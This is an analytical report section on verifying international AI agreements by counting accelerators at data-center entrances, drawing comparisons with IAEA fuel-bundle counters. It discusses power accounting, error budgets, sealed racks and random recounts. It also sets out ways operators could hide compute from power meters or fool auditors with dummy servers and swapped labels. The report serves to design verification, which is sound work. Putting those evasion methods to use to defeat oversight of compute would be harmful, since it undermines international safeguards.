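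*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements into categories. These include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, chip registries and power monitoring, but not counting at doors. Scher and Thiergart's monitored openings don't have their own category because the paper merges similar measures.

The proposals therefore borrow the IAEA's inspections, inventories, cameras and seals, and when they discuss entrances, they use the gate of a missile factory as their model. These methods depend on people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The IAEA developed its unattended counters for CANDU reactors to address the same two problems.

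### Power accounting as a check on the declared number

Power accounting compares the electricity a data center uses with the amount its declared accelerators should need. Scher and Thiergart propose it to gain confidence that there are no undeclared chips. It complements a door count because it doesn't depend on labels, pictures or keys. An accelerator smuggled past the camera still needs electricity to do any work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that an individual accelerator's power use is hard to falsify without physical changes.

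The highest power that the declared equipment could draw is:

maximum power = number of accelerators × maximum power for each + cooling, networking and other equipment

If the meter reads more than this, the data center must contain something undeclared. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each, including their share of the server. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 10 MW for 10,000, or 1 kW each. A reading of 130 MW would therefore mean 100,000 accelerators by the first estimate and 130,000 by the second.

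Even inspectors who know the equipment well cannot detect a small number of extra accelerators from the total power use of a large data center. An error of 1% in 130 MW is 1.3 MW, enough for 1,000 H100s. Normal variation in the workload could hide even more. If the declared accelerators use 90% of their maximum power on average, another 10,000 could run at full power without pushing the total above 130 MW. Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by asking what work the accelerators were doing and how much power it should take, but then they would depend on the operator's answer.

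Scher and Thiergart warn that the check becomes difficult when a data center mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary ones. They also estimate that computing performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. An operator who secretly replaced its accelerators with ones two years newer could therefore get about 2.6 times as much computing from the same electricity, with no change in the meter reading.

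Power accounting is also of little use for tracking accelerators that are switched off. A crate of spare accelerators draws no power, so it could enter or leave without affecting the meter. Removing working accelerators would reduce the power draw, but an operator could make up the difference with electric heaters. The meters must also cover backup generators and any other supply on the site.

Two experiments in 2026 measured how much a power reading can reveal about a known accelerator. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much secret computing an operator could hide from a perfect meter. The difficulty is that one calculation doesn't always cost the same amount of energy. It depends on the numbers involved, the format they are stored in, and the chip's voltage. The verifier has to allow for the most expensive honest way of doing the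 declared work. A cheater can do that work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on something else:

hidden work = [(highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations + possible savings on overhead] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose a declared operation can use anywhere from 0.8 to 1 unit of energy, a hidden one uses 0.8, and the overhead is fixed. The operator could then hide one operation for every four it declared (0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1/4), as long as the machine had enough spare time.

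Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 accelerators. In the worst case, they couldn't use the meter to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. This can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a simpler format that runs twice as fast. A schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work hid at least 41%. With the tightest additional restrictions, which included repeating the declared work under known conditions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

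These percentages refer to work on declared machines, so they can't be converted into a number of undeclared chips. But the same uncertainty affects a chip count, because energy saved on declared accelerators could run extra ones elsewhere in the building. The results suggest that a single meter for the whole site would be a weak check unless the verifier knew a lot about the work.

A more detailed signal can reveal what kind of work an accelerator is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of data. Kimpson trained a program on the current drawn while the accelerator was idle or running an existing model, and the program raised an alarm when the current no longer fit those patterns. On a day of test recordings, it caught all 188 scored episodes in which the operator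 switched to forbidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The test also showed how such a monitor can fail without anyone noticing. The program set its alarm threshold from recordings of permitted work. When those recordings included idle periods that it hadn't seen while learning, the threshold rose so far that the program missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. A verifier could discover this failure by running known training and checking that the alarm went off. But if the operator secretly ran a little training during the threshold recordings, the program could still pass that check while missing training that ran alongside permitted work.

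Kimpson's sensor was on a single, known accelerator, so the experiment didn't test counting. If verifiers put a sensor on every accelerator's supply cable, they could count the accelerators in operation by counting the cables carrying current. They would miss any accelerator on a cable without a sensor. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the world had a few million high-performance AI chips, and that making enough sensors to monitor their activity could take from many months to a couple of years.

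## Which features of fuel counting carry over to accelerators?

### What the two problems have in common

Fuel bundles and accelerators both arrive as finished objects and stay intact in use, so inspectors can count them instead of weighing or sampling them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes AI chips as physical, countable and produced by a highly concentrated supply chain. Large data centers have fences, guards and loading docks. An agreement could require every accelerator to pass through one equipment entrance, as spent fuel passes through a port.

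Inspectors could then do the same kind of sum as for a reactor core:

accelerators inside = accelerators there at the start + arrivals − departures

The operator's register would give a declared figure for each term. The manufacturer's sales records would provide another check on arrivals, much as the supplier's records did for Pakistan's reactor while it imported its fuel. A data center has an advantage over a CANDU core, because inspectors can open the racks and check the count.

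### Seven points of comparison

| Point | Fuel bundle at a CANDU station | Accelerator at a data center | Easier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Gamma rays that nobody can switch off | A label, an image or, when powered, a reply to a query | Bundle |
| Exits | A few ports built for fuel | Doors, docks and emergency exits, often in several buildings | Bundle |
| Human access | Deadly without shielding | Technicians handle it by hand | Bundle |
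| Size and shielding | 24 kg, and needs heavy shielding | Fits in a rucksack, and foil blocks a radio tag | Bundle |
| Ordinary traffic | Little except spent fuel | People, tools and similar-looking spare parts | Bundle |
| Starting inventory | Inspectors can't count the core | Inspectors can open racks and query chips | Accelerator |
| Harm from one missed item | About 1/110 of a significant quantity | From 1/16 to 1/100,000 of a violation, depending on the proposal | Usually the accelerator |

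The bundle's advantage in the first five rows comes from its radiation, which gives counters something to detect, keeps people away from the bundle, and forces the station to move it with heavy machinery through a few shielded openings. A data center would have to use rules, walls and guards instead.

The number of exits is the easiest of these to change. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), mostly engineers at Meta, write in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a cluster of more than 100,000 accelerators inevitably spans several buildings. Inspectors could put their counter at the fence around the whole site, so that transfers between buildings wouldn't affect the count. They could also put alarms on emergency exits, which would work like the yes/no monitors at a CANDU station. Staff entrances are harder to monitor because people use them all day, and each person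 could be carrying an accelerator.

A chip factory may be a better place for a counter. An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches how states could verify each other's declared stocks of AI chips. Baker suggests continuously monitoring the gates of chip factories, where there are few sites and finished chips mostly travel outwards. For data centers, the sketch relies on declarations, inspections, cameras and checks of the building's design, with no automatic counter at the door.

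If inspectors install a counter before the first delivery, the total starts from zero, as it did at Bruce B. At a data center already in operation, they would first have to count the accelerators there. Counting 100,000 accelerators would be a lot of work, but inspectors could repeat the count whenever they lost confidence in the total.

### How many accelerators would cross the boundary?

A site with 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72 would have 1,389 racks. How much hardware moves in and out depends on how often accelerators fail and how often the operator replaces the whole stock.

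Public data cover interruptions to training, which are much more common than replacements. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators and cites figures from Meta's training of Llama 3. The last column of the table scales each record to 100,000 accelerators over a year, assuming eight accelerators per server where the source counts servers.

| Source of the data | Accelerators | Record | Interruptions a year at 100,000 |
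|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 10,500 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 17,300 |
| Lablup | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 22,400 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, largest scale | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 29,200 |

The rates in the first and last rows come from the same paper but differ by a factor of almost three, so the rate evidently doesn't scale simply with the number of accelerators.

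Most interruptions don't require removing hardware from the building. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 214 of 678 interruptions (32%) to faults in an accelerator's memory, processor or cooling contact. Applying that share to the table gives between 3,300 and 9,200 accelerator faults a year. Staff can fix some of these without replacing anything. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 accelerators. Lablup lists restarts, resets and reboots as the remedies for GPU error codes.

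Other evidence suggests that repairs are more frequent. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of these failures needed repair by the vendor. None of these sources gives a yearly replacement rate for accelerators, so I assume 5,000 replacements a year, or 5% of the stock. In each replacement, one accelerator leaves and one arrives, which makes 10,000 crossings a year.

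Suppose the operator also replaces its whole stock every five years. That adds an average of 20,000 departures and 20,000 arrivals a year, bringing the total to 50,000 crossings. Point Lepreau's bundle counter registers about 2,400 pairs a year, so the data center has about 20 times as many crossings. If technicians sent away a whole server of eight accelerators to repair one, 5,000 repairs would produce 80,000 crossings instead of 10,000.

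Other spare parts would come through the same entrance. In the list by Salpekar and colleagues, plug-in devices, drives, network equipment, ordinary memory and cooling together caused 192 interruptions, almost as many as accelerators did. The counter would have to distinguish these parts from accelerators, as the monitor at Fugen had to distinguish cover plugs from fuel.

### The error budget

The accumulation formula used for bundles also works for accelerators, except that missed crossings can cancel out. Nearly all bundles cross the port in the same direction, so almost every miss lowers the running total. At a data center in steady operation, arrivals and departures are about equal. A missed arrival makes the total too low and a missed departure makes it too high, so the expected error is about zero if the counter misses both equally often. The total still has a random error of about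 √(Np), where N is the number of crossings and p is the chance of missing each one.

The table uses 50,000 crossings a year and assumes no false counts. The miss rates are assumptions, because nobody has built such a counter and measured how often it misses.

| Assumed miss rate | Missed crossings in three months | Error after a year if arrivals and departures are missed equally | Error after a year if only departures are missed |
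|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 125 | ±22 | 250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 or 13 | ±7 | 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 or 2 | ±2 | 2 or 3 |

If false counts were as common as misses, the errors in the third column would be about 1.4 times as large.

Even if a data center's counter missed 1 crossing in 100, its total would typically be off by only 22 accelerators out of 100,000 after a year. But hundreds of individual mistakes can largely cancel out in the total, and inspectors would have to explain each of them. At Point Lepreau, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce a discrepancy about every five months. To give inspectors as few discrepancies to investigate, the data center's counter could miss only about 1 crossing in 21,000.

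However, each discrepancy should be easier to resolve than at a reactor. If the register lists accelerator 48,213 in a certain slot, an inspector can check the slot or query the chip for its identifier. A missed fuel bundle may already be under water in a stack of thousands, or still in a fuelling machine that nobody can approach.

The last column is more worrying because errors in one direction could be deliberate. An operator that wanted to remove accelerators would try to make the counter miss departures but still register arrivals. Inspectors should therefore record misses separately for each direction, not just in total.

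### Counting sealed racks

If new accelerators arrive in sealed racks of 72 and old ones leave the same way, replacing 20,000 accelerators a year takes 278 racks in each direction. The counter would register 556 racks and 10,000 individual accelerators going to or from repair, so the number of events would fall from 50,000 to about 10,600. A full rack weighs more than a tonne, so it is much harder to overlook than a single accelerator.

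The smallest violation in Baker's scenario involves 10,000 chips, which would fill 139 racks. A significant quantity of plutonium takes about 110 CANDU bundles. By that standard, missing a rack matters about as much as missing a bundle, and missing one accelerator matters far less.

Grouping accelerators into racks doesn't reduce the average number the counter misses, unless the counter is better at detecting racks than single accelerators. If it misses 1 in 1,000 events of either kind, it would still miss an average of 50 accelerators a year, but most of them would come from missing a whole rack about once every two years.

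Repairs are the biggest practical problem. With 5,000 replacements a year, technicians would open the average rack 3.6 times. If faults occurred at random, only about 38 of the 1,389 racks would stay sealed all year. Inspectors would spend much of their time checking and replacing seals.

More racks would stay sealed if faults were concentrated in a few servers. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. But operators excluded some servers because they were slow, or as a precaution, so this doesn't measure how often anyone had to open a server.

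A better solution may be to leave failed accelerators in place and open the racks only on agreed dates, with inspectors present. At a failure rate of 5% a year, 1.25% of the accelerators would have failed by the end of a quarter, and the average loss over the quarter would be about 0.6%. If each failure also put the other seven accelerators in its server out of use, the average loss could approach 5%. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, Cankaya expects verification to be acceptable only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Quarterly repairs might meet the 1% limit, but not if each failure disables a whole server.

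### How many missing accelerators would matter?

The IAEA can base its planning on 8 kg of plutonium because physics and engineering set a rough minimum for a weapon. AI has no comparable figure. Baker's scenario assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. For comparison, Baker notes that Google trained its PaLM model on about 6,000 chips over two months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets its lower limit for large-scale computing at thousands of chips for several months. MIRI's draft treaty would regulate any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

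The choice of threshold affects the required accuracy far more than any likely improvement in the counter. At a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, if the counter missed only departures, the site would lose track of 25 accelerators a year. It would exceed a threshold of 16 in about eight months but take 400 years to reach one of 10,000. Cankaya leaves open how much secret computing would be enough to defeat an agreement.

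The limit would probably apply to a whole country. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a difficult case, in which developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. Accelerators missing from different sites could then be used together. A country with 3 million accelerators would have the equivalent of 30 of the example sites. If their counters missed 1 departure in 100, 7,500 accelerators a year would leave unrecorded, and the total would pass 10,000 after 16 months.

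Slow theft is a less serious problem for accelerators than for fuel, because a violation requires both accelerators and months of running them. Someone with 1,000 hidden accelerators would need ten years to do as much computing as 10,000 could do in one, and by then much newer hardware would be available. By contrast, plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a thief who spends 14 years collecting 8 kg of plutonium loses almost none of it to decay.

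Stealing accelerators one at a time is also risky. Suppose a door check catches 1 theft in 100, independently on each attempt. A thief would have practically no chance of removing 10,000 accelerators one by one without getting caught, but would have about a 25% chance of removing them as 139 racks and a 93% chance of removing them in seven trucks of 20 racks each. So the door check must be very good at detecting trucks and racks, but it could be mediocre at detecting a single accelerator in a bag. This reasoning fails if a thief finds a trick that works every time, because the thief then takes the risk only once.

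Random recounts may be a cheaper way to detect large losses. Baker gives this formula for the number of chips that inspectors must check each year:

n = F × ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

Here P is the desired probability of detection, M is the number of missing chips that would matter, N is the total number of chips, and F is how many times a year inspectors repeat the exercise. For a country with 3 million declared accelerators, one check a year and a 90% chance of detection, the results are:

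| Missing accelerators that would matter | Accelerators to check each year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 690 |
| 1,000 | 6,900 |
| 16 | 430,000 |

Checking 690 accelerators a year is a small task. Baker calculates a need for between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year, but deliberately assumes far more chips than existed, 2.5 billion. For comparison, Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year during inventory checks and verify another 25,000 seals.

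This is a serious argument against building a counter at the door. A CANDU station needs one partly because inspectors can't take a random sample from a running core. At a data center, if the threshold is in the thousands, a modest number of surprise recounts could reveal a large loss without any record of movements.

The counter would still have two advantages over a yearly recount. It could show when and where accelerators left, whereas a recount might find the loss many months later. It could also register undeclared arrivals, which Baker would have inspectors search for separately.

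Operators might also claim that any accelerator an inspector asked to see had just left the site. To counter this, Baker proposes requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives.

### Dummies and false labels

Both the counter and the recounts depend on recognizing a real accelerator. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, gives the official account of the Super Micro case. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while the defendants arranged to send them on to China. A shipping company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes. The defendants allegedly used thousands of non-working replicas in all, and filled a warehouse with replicas in August 2025 to satisfy the manufacturer's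 auditors. Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, two people allegedly loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to the replicas and their boxes.

One of the three, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The allegations against Liaw and the third defendant remain unproven.

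The alleged scheme was large enough to matter even by Baker's standard. Prosecutors say servers worth about $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At roughly $31,000 per H100, the price implied by MIRI's draft treaty, that would buy about 16,000 accelerators. The real number was probably lower because the price of a server includes other parts.

A counter that read labels at the warehouse door would not have stopped this. It would have missed the real servers, which would have left in unmarked boxes, and the dummies could have arrived without labels and received them inside. The running total would not have changed, and an inspector who counted labels would have found the expected number.

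False labels can also hide real accelerators. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), an affidavit by a Commerce Department special agent, describes a May 2025 visit to a New Jersey warehouse where agents, one of them undercover, saw people replacing the labels on real Nvidia accelerators with ones for "SANDKYAN", apparently a fake company. The export papers allegedly described the goods as adapters or controllers. A label reader would have missed these accelerators, whereas it would have counted the Super Micro dummies as real.

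Irradiated fuel is much harder to replace with a dummy than a server is. A convincing substitute for a newly discharged bundle would have to deliver a dose of about 1,000 sieverts an hour at one metre, and handling it would require heavy machinery. Most other objects that radioactive at a reactor are also fuel bundles. If the operator used one as a substitute, it would be missing from somewhere else, unless it was made from undeclared uranium. A dummy server costs little, and using one leaves nothing missing elsewhere.

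The two records also differ in how much deception they contain. Baker found no sign that any state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. A successful secret diversion would be missing from the public record, so Baker's finding doesn't prove that the counters would catch a determined cheat. With accelerators, prosecutors have already obtained a guilty plea in a case involving elaborate deception.

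The best response is to test the labelled hardware itself. An inspector could choose servers at random, power them up and check them by attestation, which a non-working replica would fail immediately. A short computing test could also catch a cheaper working chip that used a stolen key to pass attestation. Seals could then keep the result valid until the next inspection.

Cankaya would not rely on seals or signing keys alone to protect against counterfeits. The proposed system would also continuously monitor who entered and left a data center and which devices they touched. The Super Micro case partly supports this, because surveillance cameras allegedly recorded the people moving the labels. No inspectorate was continuously monitoring either warehouse, so the cases show how labels can fail but not how well a combination of methods would work.

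Cankaya argues that the combination doesn't have to be perfect, because a state that wants to stay in an agreement while secretly breaking it has to avoid detection every time. It should be deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds what it expects to gain. But a cheat can blame a discrepancy on a malfunction, and that excuse is more believable if the counter produces 125 discrepancies a quarter. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure how often the equipment raises false alarms and to agree in advance on how to investigate alarms.

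### Where accelerators are and what they compute

Someone who wants plutonium from a CANDU bundle has to take the bundle out of the storage bay and process it elsewhere, so a bundle's presence in the bay is good evidence that nobody is misusing it. An accelerator, however, can do forbidden work without leaving its rack, so a count could be correct for all 100,000 accelerators while they were training a model that an agreement prohibited.

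Baker and colleagues divide the task of verifying rules on AI into four goals. The first two concern uses the operator has declared, and the other two concern undeclared uses. The right-hand column shows what counting accelerators at the door could add.

| Goal | Contribution of a door count |
|---|---|
| Check that models and their outputs were produced as declared | None |
| Check that the declared models, data and code have the required properties | None |
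| Account for all use of known data centers | The number of accelerators whose use the operator must explain |
| Find hidden data centers and large hidden collections of chips | Evidence that accelerators have not left declared sites |

For the last goal, the count is not enough because it leaves out accelerators that never entered a declared site. Inspectors would need sales records, factory monitoring or intelligence to find those.

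Harack and colleagues think the central difficulty in verifying AI agreements is checking rules about computations. They judge that states couldn't verify regulation of data-center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify an agreement to share AI chips if the supplier accepted the risk of misuse.

Monitoring how accelerators are used works only for the ones inspectors know about. Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect verification system that covers 80% of a state's computing hardware, and ask how much the other 20% should worry inspectors. If the state had 100,000 accelerators, 20,000 would be outside the system, twice the number in the smallest violation Baker considers. A reliable count would show how many accelerators were outside the system, or at least how many declared ones had moved outside it.

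Some rules also concern only location or quantity. An export control may forbid accelerators in a certain country, and a treaty could limit how many a state may own. Inspectors checking these rules would not need to know what the accelerators were computing, and a count backed by tests to detect dummy accelerators could provide most of the evidence.
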